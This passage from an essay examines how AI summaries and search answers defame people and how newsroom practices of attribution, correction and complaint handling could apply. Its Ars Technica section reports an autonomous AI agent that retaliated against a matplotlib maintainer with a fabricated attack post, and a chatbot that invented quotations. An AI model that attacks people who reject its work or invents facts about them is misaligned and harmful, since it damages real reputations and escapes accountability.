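AI companies can reasonably object that they cannot ask for comment before each of millions of answers. A reader expects a reply in seconds, much less than AP's "reasonable amount of time". Contacting the subject could also expose the reader. If a chatbot emailed a man to ask about a conviction, he might guess which neighbour or employer had been looking him up.

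The objection holds for individual answers, but a company could ask the subject about each claim once and reuse the result. Many readers search for the same well-known people, so there are far fewer distinct damaging claims than answers. The company could start with claims that its software has drafted repeatedly, which would also make it harder to identify any one reader. It could invite people to confirm basic details about themselves in advance, to help distinguish people who share a name. If a subject has already responded publicly, the software could find and include that response.

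That would still leave many claims about obscure people that nobody has time to check. A newspaper can hold the story, and Reuters tells its journalists that it is "better to be late than wrong". The AI company can leave out the claim, because it does not have to tell readers about the alleged crimes of every private person.

### True facts about powerful people

A more serious objection is that strict screening would protect politicians, executives and celebrities from true reports about their conduct. Powerful people can afford lawyers to dispute every detail, and a company that wants to avoid trouble may prefer to say nothing.

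Newsroom experience gives this worry some support. Generocity (2021) reported on interviews with journalists in Western Europe and North America, most of whom would name a politician or celebrity accused of a major crime. But Dutch reporters often ignored accusations of domestic violence or sexual harassment against such people, which they considered private, while American reporters were more likely to treat them as news. A company that followed the Dutch reporters' practice would hide information that many voters would want.

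Before publishing a damaging claim, an AI system should check that it is about the right person and supported by evidence. It should not screen claims by how embarrassing they are or how important their subject is. Well-known people should be easy to identify, because reports about them usually include their office or employer. Evidence is harder to assess, because many true accounts of harassment never reach a court, and a rule that accepted only court records would suppress them. Two independent newsroom investigations should be enough, provided that the summary presents the claim as an allegation. The summary should include any denial from the subject, but a denial should not block the claim.

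When a search product leaves a claim out of its summary, it can still list the articles below. A reader who wants to know about a minister's past can open them, and the newsrooms that published them have at least had the chance to ask the minister for comment.

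## Attribution: saying who made the claim and what they said

Some damaging claims deserve reporting even though no newsroom can establish that they are true. A newspaper can publish them as allegations if it uses *attribution*, which means telling readers who made each claim and exactly what that person or body said.

Attribution lets readers judge the source, since a police spokesperson, a business rival and an anonymous post deserve different amounts of trust. It also determines what the publisher is asserting. "Police say she stole the money" is true if the police said so, whether or not she stole it. An AI summary that drops "police say" states the theft as fact, a claim its source does not support.

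### Why "police say" is not a legal defence

Under the *repetition rule* in English libel law, someone who repeats a defamatory allegation is responsible for the allegation itself. A newspaper that writes "police say" is therefore not safe merely because the police did say it. In the High Court judgment *Hiranandani-Vandrevala v Times Newspapers Ltd*, Nicol (2016) explained that a court will treat "X is alleged to be a fraudster" as meaning that X is a fraudster. A publisher that wants to defend the statement as true must then prove the fraud, not just that someone alleged it.

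Judges apply the rule less mechanically than this suggests. In that case, The Sunday Times had reported a company's fraud allegations against its former chief executive, who denied them. According to 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the court found that the articles meant there were "cogent grounds to suspect" fraud, which is less serious than guilt. The court pointed to the denials, the frequent use of words such as "alleged", and the fact that the paper had not adopted the allegations as its own.

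English courts place such meanings on a scale, set out in the High Court's *TJM v Chief Constable* (2022). A level 1 text means that the person is guilty, a level 2 text that there are reasonable grounds to suspect guilt, and a level 3 text that there are only grounds to investigate. According to 5RB, a judge held in a 2017 case about a political biography that a text reaches level 1 if it adopts or endorses the allegation, which can happen through "bald repetition".

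Careful attribution therefore reduces what a publisher has to prove, but is not a complete defence. AI summaries can lose this protection, because shortening a text tends to remove the features that helped The Sunday Times. A one-line notification about the same article might have no room for the denials, and without them it would come close to simply repeating the allegation.

American law starts from a similar position. Someone who republishes a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The main exception is the *fair report privilege*, which covers reports of court hearings, legislative sessions and official news conferences. The Media Law Resource Center's *The Effective Use of the Fair Report Privilege* (2012) explains that the privilege applies even if the statements reported were false. To qualify, according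 to the Digital Media Law Project's *Fair Report Privilege*, the publisher must rely on an official document or statement, make clear that it is the source, and use it fairly and accurately.

A short report can qualify, because the standard legal formulation allows "a fair abridgement" of the proceedings. If courts extended the privilege to AI products, an accurate summary of a court record might meet all three conditions. ChatGPT's claim about Mark Walters would not have, because the lawsuit it was summarizing did not involve him.

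The English privilege for court reports does not cover every document in a court file. In *Stern v Piper*, an earlier case that Nicol discussed, The Mail on Sunday quoted a sworn statement from a debt case. The Court of Appeal held that the repetition rule applied and that the paper could not rely on the privilege because nobody had yet used the statement in a public hearing. An AI product that retrieves court filings would need a way to identify those already used in a public hearing.

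In 2009 Canada's Supreme Court recognised a further exception, called *reportage*, for cases where the public interest lies mainly in the fact that someone made the statement, according to Mondaq's *Historic defamation decision recognizes new defence*. An example would be one party leader accusing another of corruption. The exception would have been little use to Google in the MacIsaac case, because by MacIsaac's account nobody had accused him of anything before the claims in the Overview appeared.

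### How an accusation becomes a conviction

An *accusation* is anyone's claim that a person did something wrong. A *charge* is a formal accusation by police or a prosecutor that opens a criminal case. A *conviction* is a court's finding of guilt, after a trial or a guilty plea. Many accused people never face charges, and courts acquit some who do.

An AI product can lose these distinctions gradually. In this invented example, each version summarizes the one above it.

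| Version | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | "The parents' association at a Norwich school has accused its former treasurer, Daniel Holt, of taking £8,000. Police are looking into the complaint. Holt denies taking any money." | |
| Digest of the article | "Former school treasurer Daniel Holt faces accusations of theft over a missing £8,000." | The accuser and the denial are gone |
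| Search answer | "Daniel Holt, a former school treasurer, faces theft charges over £8,000." | An accusation is now a charge |
| Chatbot reply | "Yes, Daniel Holt was convicted of stealing £8,000 from a school." | A charge is now a conviction |

The digest is accurate, but a reader can no longer tell whether the police or an angry parent made the accusation. The next change is easy to make because "charge" can mean any accusation in everyday English, and "faces theft charges" is a common phrase. The last change might happen if a user asks whether Holt is the treasurer who stole from the school, and the model accepts the premise. The article was at level 2 at most on the English scale, and the reply is at level 1.

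A checker that compared each version only with the one before it might approve the first two changes. *Deep research* products, in which several AI agents gather material for a longer report, have a similar weakness. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case in which a search tool invented a claim and two agents then passed it on. The claim reached the reader with citations to real articles that did not contain it. In another case, the agent writing the final report had copied its notes accurately, but the notes cited a document that did not support the figures, so only a check against the original document would have found the error.

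### An audit of 41,331 summaries

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet on 15,000 political articles from 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in each browser and requested a summary in the default way. All three browsers produced valid summaries for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total.

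A language model, GPT-5.5, then split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names. It compared each sentence with the article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A sentence failed if even one detail was unsupported.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
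| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced more summaries with no errors, so its errors were concentrated in fewer summaries. Accuracy hardly varied with an outlet's politics, and summaries of crime stories were no less accurate than those of miscellaneous news after the researchers controlled for other differences.

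To validate the method, human annotators labelled 880 sentences from 90 summaries, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 94%. A judge that approved every sentence would have agreed on about 81%, which makes the 94% less impressive. It is still a good result, particularly as two human annotators agreed with each other on only 87% of the sentences they both labelled.

The researchers then sorted the 163 inaccurate sentences in this sample by type. Attribution errors were the largest group, accounting for 11 of the 19 contradicted sentences (57.9%) and 40 of the 144 unverifiable ones (27.8%). Many merged two speakers' statements, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". In one article, a rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, while local officials said only that they expected sweeps in several cities. The summary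 attributed the advocate's details to the officials as well.

Entirely invented claims were much rarer, at nine sentences in 880. Xia and colleagues conclude that browser summaries are broadly accurate and that most errors are minor. They also conclude that earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, which asked chatbots questions about the news, gave a gloomier picture. Summaries were usually calmer than the articles, and 56% of articles that expressed anger had less angry summaries. Their favourable conclusion is fair for the task they tested, which was summarizing one political article that the reader already has open.

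The sample contained about one attribution error for every 17 sentences, or more than one for every two summaries. Such errors can harm the people in the articles, although in political news it may not matter much which of two officials made a prediction. If police say they are investigating a man and a neighbour says he did it, a summary that says "police and neighbours say he did it" gives the neighbour's accusation the authority of the police.

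Xia and colleagues also looked at 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries expressed it in all three browsers. This usually happened because the summaries condensed claims and weakened the hedging around them. The accusation against Holt became more serious in the same way.

The audit measures faithfulness to the source rather than truth, and it checks only the sentences a summary contains. A summary that reports the accusation against Holt but omits the denial would lose no marks. GPT-5.5 was instructed to ignore references to an article's author and outlet, so a summary that credited a story to the wrong newspaper would not have lost marks either. Because each summary drew on a single open page, the test provides little evidence about mistaken identity.

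### Citations that do not support the sentence

Search answers and chatbots often attribute claims by adding a link. This works only if the linked page supports the sentence, and in the Munich case the law firm's article did not.

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to measure how often the citations in Google's AI Overviews support what the Overviews say. Oumi ran factual questions from SimpleQA, a public test set, through Google, according to Webb (2026) in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Of the 1,609 Overviews it could assess, 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. About a third of individual claims lacked support.

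A newer model did not fix this. Oumi compared Overviews' answers to 158 questions before and after Google moved the feature from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than a third. Most of Google's citations link to a specific passage, and Oumi compared claims with those passages, so support elsewhere on the page did not count. Oumi also used its own AI model as the judge, and it sells tools for building such models. Its staff did check a small sample by hand. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. That objection is partly reasonable for trivia, but there is no obvious reason why citations would be better for a search about a local treasurer.

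*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's syndicated version of the Times story, reports that Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when the right answer was 1986. Google cited an undated Facebook post, a travel blog with vague information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a reader could have opened all three and still not known the answer.

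More citations do not mean more accurate answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of responses, the lowest rate of any model they tested, but ranked third for accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses and ranked fifth. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reviews earlier work, including medical audits in which sources did not fully support up to 90% of chatbot responses. A company that counts how many of its answers have links is therefore not measuring whether those answers are accurate or supported by their sources.

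### How many readers open the links

Even a good citation helps only the readers who open it. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people surveyed in six countries said they consistently clicked the source links in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a 2026 British survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The AOP has an interest in low numbers because its members lose traffic when readers do not click, but the figures are self-reported and may be too high.

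Some readers use links to check claims. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that wanting to verify the news or learn about its source was a more common reason for clicking through among chatbot users than among search or social media users. Wanting more detail was still the most common reason, at 51%.

The name of the cited source affects readers even if they never click the link. In the same Ipsos survey of 1,000 people, more than 90% of those who completely trusted the cited source trusted the AI answer. The figure was about 25% for a source they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10% for one they completely distrusted (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*). These are correlations, and the AOP, the publishers' trade body, has an interest in showing that its members' names are valuable, but the effect is plausible. People are also more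 likely to accept an answer without clicking if they trust the source, according to the AOP's summary of the research (2026). A false claim about someone is therefore most persuasive, and least likely to be checked, when it links to a respected newspaper that never made the claim.

### Attribution in an AI product

Most readers will not open the link, so the sentence itself has to say who made the claim. "Parents' group accuses ex-treasurer of taking £8,000; he denies it" is short enough for a phone notification. It names the accuser, which is more useful than "according to reports" or the name of the newspaper alone. It also keeps its meaning if someone copies it into a message or another AI product summarizes it. If a format has no room for both the accuser and the denial, the product should leave out the accusation.

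Attributing every sentence would make summaries tedious, so a product could limit this rule to damaging or disputed claims. Attribution also doesn't make a weak claim fit to publish. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's test, according to the Miami Herald. "A Reddit user says Holt is a thief" may be accurate, but a careful editor wouldn't print it without other evidence.

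For legal status, the software should copy the source's word, not use a synonym. It could keep a list of terms such as "arrested", "charged", "pleaded guilty", "convicted" and "acquitted", and block any summary that applies one of them to a person when the original source does not. This would have stopped both the "charges" and the "conviction" in Holt's case. The product should also give the date, in case the person's status has since changed.

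Copying the source's exact word avoids disputes over paraphrasing. The First Amendment Coalition's *Can a Newspaper Be Held Liable For How it Described Court Documents* (2020) answers a question from a newsroom that had described a man as "convicted". He complained that he had pleaded guilty and so was never convicted. A guilty plea normally leads to a conviction, but he would have had no reason to complain if the newsroom had written "pleaded guilty".

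Finally, each damaging claim should link to the passage that supports it. Google links to specific passages, so this is technically possible, although Oumi's results suggest that the passage is often the wrong one. One likely reason is that the model writes the claim first and the software then looks for a source to match it.

An alternative is to select the source sentences first and have the model only rephrase them. Violet B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Where did you get that?*, using experiments from 2023 with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. In all three document collections, human judges found the rephrased summaries easier to trace to supporting passages. The sources fully supported at least 74% of the rephrased sentences for news agency stories and reports on cyberattacks, and 59% for a messier collection of social media posts and news about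 disasters. The two kinds of summary covered the important content about equally well.

Violet B and colleagues cite another study in which people found freely written answers up to three times as useful as text closer to its sources. But in the freely written answers, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and checking a citation took up to three times as long. Many readers would accept that tradeoff for a recipe or a travel plan, but the company should choose the version that a reader can check when the sentence is about whether Daniel Holt is a thief.

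## Corrections, updates, clarifications and retractions

Some false claims will get past even careful checking and attribution. Once readers have seen one, the publisher has to decide what to tell them. Newsrooms choose among four kinds of notice, mainly by asking whether the statement was wrong when they published it. They can also make a silent edit, changing the text without telling readers. The invented story about Daniel Holt, the former school treasurer whom a parents' association accused of taking £8,000, could lead to any of these.

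| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The statement was wrong when published | "We wrongly reported that police had charged Daniel Holt. They have not." |
| Update | The statement was right, but the facts have changed | "On May 4 police closed their inquiry into Holt without charges." |
| Clarification | The statement was accurate but could mislead | "We reported that Holt resigned in March. He was moving away, and nobody had accused him at the time." |
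| Retraction | The story or its central claim is unreliable | "We have withdrawn this story because the letter accusing Holt was a forgery." |
| Silent edit | Never, for an error of fact | "Charged" becomes "accused", with no notice |

### What newsroom policies require

An embarrassed publisher has a reason to pick the mildest label, so AP requires the word "correction" for every factual error and bans "recasts", "fixes", "clarifies", "minor edits" and "changes" as substitutes. If a newspaper published a "clarification" saying that police had not charged Holt, readers would assume that the original story was accurate. When AP corrects an error from a previous day, it also asks subscribing outlets that used the wrong information to carry the correction.

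The New York Times requires editors to label the correction of a factual error even if they notice it seconds after publication. The Concord Monitor quoted the newspaper's explanation of its policy: "There is no five-second rule." Typos are exempt, according to *How to handle online news corrections*.

The paper has not always kept to this. Margaret Sullivan, then its public editor, an in-house critic who took up readers' concerns, wrote in 2013 that a notice sometimes came later than the fix and that "sometimes the correction never comes at all". She was writing about breaking news in particular, and Gannett Blog's *How does your site correct errors online* (2013) quotes the passage. Nobody appears to have measured recently how often newsrooms edit stories without telling readers.

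The San Francisco Chronicle's *Correction Policy*, dated July 2019, is looser about online stories. Editors expect to polish and expand these after posting and need not flag every change. Even when an error is significant, they should consider how long it was online when deciding whether to write a correction, although the policy elsewhere tells them to append a note when they fix a significant error. If a story named the wrong man as a murder suspect for ten minutes, the Times would have to publish a correction, but the Chronicle might not.

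The Chronicle's approach is reasonable because a breaking story can go through dozens of versions, and a notice for each would bury the important ones. But an accusation of murder is serious even if it was online only briefly. Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, grades its own notices by the gravity of the error. A misspelled name gets a brief explanation, and a reporting error on a secondary point gets a detailed one. This keeps notices of minor errors short without letting editors skip notices of serious ones.

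The Times also uses an "editors' note" for problems that are not simple errors of fact. In Columbia Journalism Review's *New York Times public editor* (2020), Philip Corbett, the Times's standards editor, gave the example of failing to ask someone for a response. These notes can take much longer to appear than corrections. One note, published six weeks after an essay ran in the paper's magazine, explained the removal from the essay of an unfounded rumour about a young doctor's death.

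### What a good notice contains

A good notice states what was wrong, what is right and when the text changed. Many of the notices on *Corrections*, a page published by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, do this in two sentences. One, dated July 22, 2024, corrects a story that named the World Trade Organization, instead of the World Health Organization, as the organisation that has long promoted breastfeeding.

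Labeling a notice a correction achieves little if the notice doesn't describe the error. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's website carried an unfilled AP template, *Correction School Shooting Minneapolis Story* (2025), which read in part, "The Associated Press erroneously reported (add details about the error)."

Most published notices are better than that, but many are unclear. Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University reviewed 600 corrections from 70 newspapers, taken from a 2005 compilation by Regret the Error, a project that tracked press mistakes. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* summarized their finding by saying that newspapers failed to meet the standard of transparency they demand of others. Because the compilation was not a random sample, the review is a poor guide to how common bad notices were, even then.

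The researchers Kampf and Daskal later found that, at every newspaper they examined, at least 79% of corrections made both the mistake and the right information reasonably clear, according to Poynter (2014). Between 6% and 21% made "no sense". The American Press Institute calls such notices "foggy" and blames a natural tendency to play down the mistake.

Kampf and Daskal also wanted newspapers to publish "thick corrections", which explain more about the mistake and the newsroom's responsibility for it. Kirstie Hettinga, a professor who has studied how journalists experience error, disagrees. In Scolman's *Correcting the record*, she argues that readers do not care where an error came from. That is probably true of a misspelled name. In a case of mistaken identity, the cause is worth including ("we confused her with another Anna Berg") so that readers understand why the claim was false and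 other publishers can avoid the same mistake.

### An arrest followed by an acquittal

Suppose a newspaper truthfully reports that police have arrested a nurse for theft, and a jury acquits her a year later. The newspaper should publish an update rather than a correction, because the report was right when published. Deborah Dwyer, a consultant who has studied accuracy in journalism, told Scolman that newsrooms should keep the two labels separate, because calling an update a correction makes readers think the newsroom made a mistake. Dwyer also pointed out that journalists aim for a story to be accurate when they publish it, while audiences expect it to be accurate when they read it.

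An AI product publishes a summary when the reader asks for it, so no time passes between publication and reading. If it tells a reader today that a nurse "faces theft charges", and the nurse has already been acquitted, the statement is wrong when published, even if it accurately summarizes last year's article. The company owes that reader a correction. It owes only an update to someone who read the same words before the acquittal.

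One story can need both a correction and an editors' note. In October 2019 the Times reported that a researcher, Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, had reviewed eight receipts attributed to the Islamic State group and concluded that they did not appear to be forgeries. Al-Tamimi had received only four of the eight, and after seeing the rest he decided that none was authentic. The Times corrected the number and added an editors' note directing readers to a new story that covered his change of mind. But the original article still gave his first conclusion when the Columbia Journalism Review revisited it in 2020. Asked whether the corrected description was accurate, al-Tamimi said that it had been accurate the day before publication but not afterward.

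### An error that came from the police

The San Francisco Chronicle lets editors handle some errors by officials within the story, for instance by writing that police have revised an earlier death count. This is reasonable if the first version read "police said eight people had died", because police did say so and the new figure is an update. If the reporter stated the death count as fact, the newspaper made an error, even if police supplied the wrong number.

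When police name the wrong suspect, careful attribution does little to protect him, because his neighbours will remember his name and forget the words "police said". The newspaper should tell readers at the top of the story that police have withdrawn the accusation, even if it attributed every sentence properly. An AI company correcting a false claim that its summary took from a newspaper can add that the newspaper made the original error.

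### A true story that still does harm

A 2009 story about a private person's shoplifting conviction may still be the first thing an employer finds about them. If the story was true and is not misleading, none of the four notices fits. Some newsrooms respond by *unpublishing*, which means removing a story, or the subject's name, from public view.

Cleveland.com, a news site in Ohio, began considering requests in 2018 to take names out of old stories about minor crimes. The Boston Globe started a similar programme, Fresh Start, in 2021. People can ask the paper to reconsider an old story about them, and editors may add new information, remove the name or make the story harder to find through search engines. AP's decision to stop naming people charged with minor crimes protects people in new stories but doesn't help those already named in old ones.

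Unpublishing can be objected to because it removes true information that someone may need, such as an employer hiring a bookkeeper who once stole from a client. It is sensible for editors to review each case, weighing how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether the person holds a position of trust. A public notice would defeat the purpose, since "we have removed Maria Lopez's name from this story about shoplifting" would publish the name again. Unpublishing, which does not involve an error, is therefore the only good case for changing a story without a notice.

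An AI product can undo this work by drawing on a stored copy of the article, or on a version another outlet still carries, and attaching the name to the conviction again. The newsroom's editors would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

### The Ars Technica retraction

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a software developer, and a news site then published invented quotations attributed to the same developer. The cases are worth comparing because the two publishers behaved very differently afterwards.

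Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the Python programming language. An AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online with little supervision. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had set this task aside for beginners.

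On February 11 the agent posted an attack of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". A second post that day, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed next steps such as monitoring whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down". Much of the attack was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, but Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent's posts also contained obviously made-up facts.

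The technology news site Ars Technica published its report on the dispute on Friday, February 13. The report attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. In one, Shambaugh appeared to warn that inaccurate content can become "part of a persistent public record". Ars had not contacted Shambaugh, who found the quotations after publication and publicly asked for a correction and an explanation. Searching the blog for each quotation would have exposed the problem in minutes.

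Benj Edwards, one of two reporters on the story, took full responsibility. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports Edwards's explanation that, while ill with a fever, Edwards used an AI tool to extract exact quotations. When the tool failed, Edwards said, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase, which went into the story as Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI systems, and Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because it could not open the page.

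Ars pulled the story the same Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to Sunday, but an Ars staff member's forum post, which a reader copied beneath Shambaugh's account, supports Friday. MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* reported that Ars also issued a short retraction on Friday, but on Sunday 404 Media found only an error page at the story's address.

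That afternoon the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note acknowledging that Ars had printed "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Fisher apologised to readers and to Shambaugh by name, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. By the end of the month Edwards had lost their job. Ars later published its policy on using AI, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* lists that policy among the responses.

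Ars could have removed the invented quotations and added a correction instead of retracting the article, because its central claim, that an agent had published an attack on Shambaugh, was true. Retracting the whole article is defensible, since invented quotations make readers doubt the rest, but some people took the retraction to mean that the broader story was wrong. Shambaugh therefore asked Ars to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction.

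The agent also published an apology, but the attack stayed online. Its anonymous operator came forward after six days and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator said their only response to the criticism was to tell the agent that "you should act more professional". Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh thought there was about a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without instruction, while 404 Media found no way to know whether the agent was acting autonomously at all.

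An apology on a separate page does not help someone who follows a link to the original accusation. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. This was an informal count by an interested party, but the result is what one would expect when the accusation stays online.

Shambaugh saw the Ars episode as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and left more than 1,300 comments under Fisher's note. By contrast, no one could trace the agent to a responsible person. The difference comes more from anonymity than from AI, since an anonymous human blogger would have been just as hard to hold responsible. Google and OpenAI are as easy to identify as Ars Technica, and either could publish a note like Fisher's.

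### Why a visible notice is better

A silent edit helps only the people who read the page afterwards. The First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert would not have learned of the error from a silent edit to the AI Overview. A notice can reach at least some earlier readers, and the subject can show it to an employer or a concert promoter. With a notice, other publishers also know to fix their copies, and outsiders can count a company's errors.

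The subjects of false claims do not always want them deleted. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record of the attack. In 2014, the Washington Post tweeted the wrong vote count for a farm bill. According to the Online News Association's *Corrections*, the paper deleted the tweet and posted a labelled correction with an image of the original. This stopped the error from spreading and kept a record of it.

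Research by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, which the Concord Monitor described, found that corrections improved people's understanding of a story but reduced their trust. A newsroom that cared only about its reputation might therefore be tempted to edit silently, which is a good reason for a firm rule against it.

The main objection to correction notices is that they repeat the falsehood. A headline such as "Anna Berg is not a fraudster" introduces the idea of fraud to readers who had never heard it. The Times and The Wall Street Journal include the original mistake in their corrections so that readers can judge it, while Reuters and the San Francisco Chronicle generally leave it out.

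The Times's practice is better for most errors, because readers need to know which fact changed. A damaging claim about a private person calls for more restraint, but the notice must still be clear to anyone who saw the error. If an AI product had merged the Leeds dentist with the Bristol bookkeeper, it could write: "An earlier answer about Anna Berg, the Leeds dentist, wrongly included a court case involving another woman of the same name." Readers who saw the fraud claim would know it was wrong, and new readers would not learn what the case was about. Some new readers might still look it up, so the objection partly holds.

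### When an AI answer simply changes

Changing a false AI answer, such as the Overview about MacIsaac, without a notice is equivalent to a silent edit for people who have already read the false version.

Adding the right information is not enough if the company never admits the error. In the Munich case, later Overviews included a note that readers should not confuse the publishers' shop with a dubious business. The note was useful to new readers, but it resembled a clarification. Because the earlier text had been false, AP's rule would have required a correction.

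A change in an AI answer is even weaker evidence of a repair than a newspaper's silent edit. An editor who silently changes an article has usually noticed the mistake and corrected it for everyone. An AI answer can change by chance, without anyone at the company knowing about the error, and one reader may see the right answer while another still sees the false claim.

Labeling every change would also make no sense, because most differences between AI answers are harmless variations in wording. The company should publish a notice when it confirms that a claim about someone was false, even if the text has already changed. Like the Times, it could allow itself no grace period after that, although deciding where to put the notice is harder when the text differs for each reader.

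## Complaints: how the person described gets an error fixed

A publisher can only correct errors it knows about, and the person described in a false claim is often the first to notice it. Newsrooms therefore rely on complaints, but the best available study suggests that they receive few and act on even fewer.

### How many errors newspapers correct

In the 2000s Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, studied ten American daily newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer. Researchers collected 3,600 locally produced news stories and asked one person named in each story, someone with first-hand knowledge of the events, to complete a survey about its accuracy. Slate reported the results in August 2007.

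About 69% of these sources responded. They identified 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories with a completed survey. The newspapers had corrected only 23 of those stories, less than 2%, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Errors went uncorrected partly because the newspapers did not know about them. Only 130 sources had asked for a correction, about one for every nine flawed stories. But those requests produced only four corrections. Maier (2009) wrote in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* that 97% of the errors reported to the ten papers went uncorrected, which matches these numbers.

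Maier counted only objective errors, most of them minor, such as a wrong age or job title. Maier took the sources' word for these errors and nobody confirmed them, so 2% is not strictly a correction rate. Editors may have looked into some of the 130 complaints and found that the story was right. But even if half of the complaints were mistaken, the papers would have corrected only 4 of 65 real errors, or about 6%.

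The study is also old. Maier and European colleagues later surveyed sources in Swiss and Italian newspaper stories and found that errors were at least as common there, but no recent study appears to have measured the correction rate again. The rate may have risen because online corrections take up no space in print, or fallen because websites make silent edits easy.

A large number of corrections can be a good sign. The New York Times published an average of one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. According to Slate, the number rose because the paper had started asking for complaints by email and through a toll-free number, so it heard about more of its errors.

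### Why so few people complain

Few people will write to a newspaper about a wrong job title, and those who deal with the reporter regularly may not want an argument. Others expect nothing to happen, and at The Washington Post they had good reason. In 2009 Andy Alexander, the paper's ombudsman (an in-house investigator of readers' complaints), wrote that for some people, reporting an error was like "sending a correction request into a black hole". He had found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them dating from 2004.

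Journalists were much more optimistic. Maier cites survey research in which most US newspaper editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. They may have meant errors that an editor had accepted, which would leave out those reported only in complaints that nobody opened.

Some remedies take little effort. A checklist for newsrooms by Trusting News, a project of the American Press Institute and the Reynolds Journalism Institute, includes inviting readers to report errors on story pages, making sure complaints sent through social media reach the right person, and putting someone in charge of corrections. The Post's backlog suggests that putting someone in charge matters most, since its readers had managed to send their requests.

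### Pressure from outside the newsroom

If a British newspaper rejects someone's complaint, they can often take it to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a regulator that most national newspapers have joined. Its code requires papers to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Complainants normally go to the newspaper first, and if the two sides have not settled after 28 days, IPSO can investigate. Its complaints committee can order the paper to publish a correction and decide where it appears. Complaining is free but does not lead to compensation. Membership is voluntary, and the Guardian and the Financial Times have not joined.

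An ombudsman has less power. Alexander could embarrass the Post in its own pages but could not order a correction. The position is also easy to abolish. The Post replaced its ombudsman with a less independent reader representative in 2013, and The New York Times dropped its public editor in 2017.

*Retraction statutes* in American states give publishers a financial reason to correct errors promptly by limiting libel damages when they do. In California, a person who wants to sue a daily or weekly news publication generally has to demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the statement. If the publication corrects the error within three weeks, about as prominently as it published the original statement, the person can recover only specific financial losses. The person also gets a correction long before a case would reach trial.

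AI companies probably cannot rely on the California law, which covers news publications and broadcasters. Extending the law to AI companies would be worthwhile, because its limit on damages would give even cautious lawyers a reason to recommend a correction.

### Complaining to an AI company

Suppose a Google AI Overview wrongly links Anna Berg, the invented Leeds dentist, to another woman's fraud conviction. Berg's first difficulty is finding out about the error. The people in Maier's survey could read the articles that named them, but a patient who sees the Overview and chooses another dentist will not tell her. The doctor in the Aachen case learned about Google's false answer only because a colleague passed it on. AI companies should therefore expect to hear about a smaller share of their errors than newspapers do.

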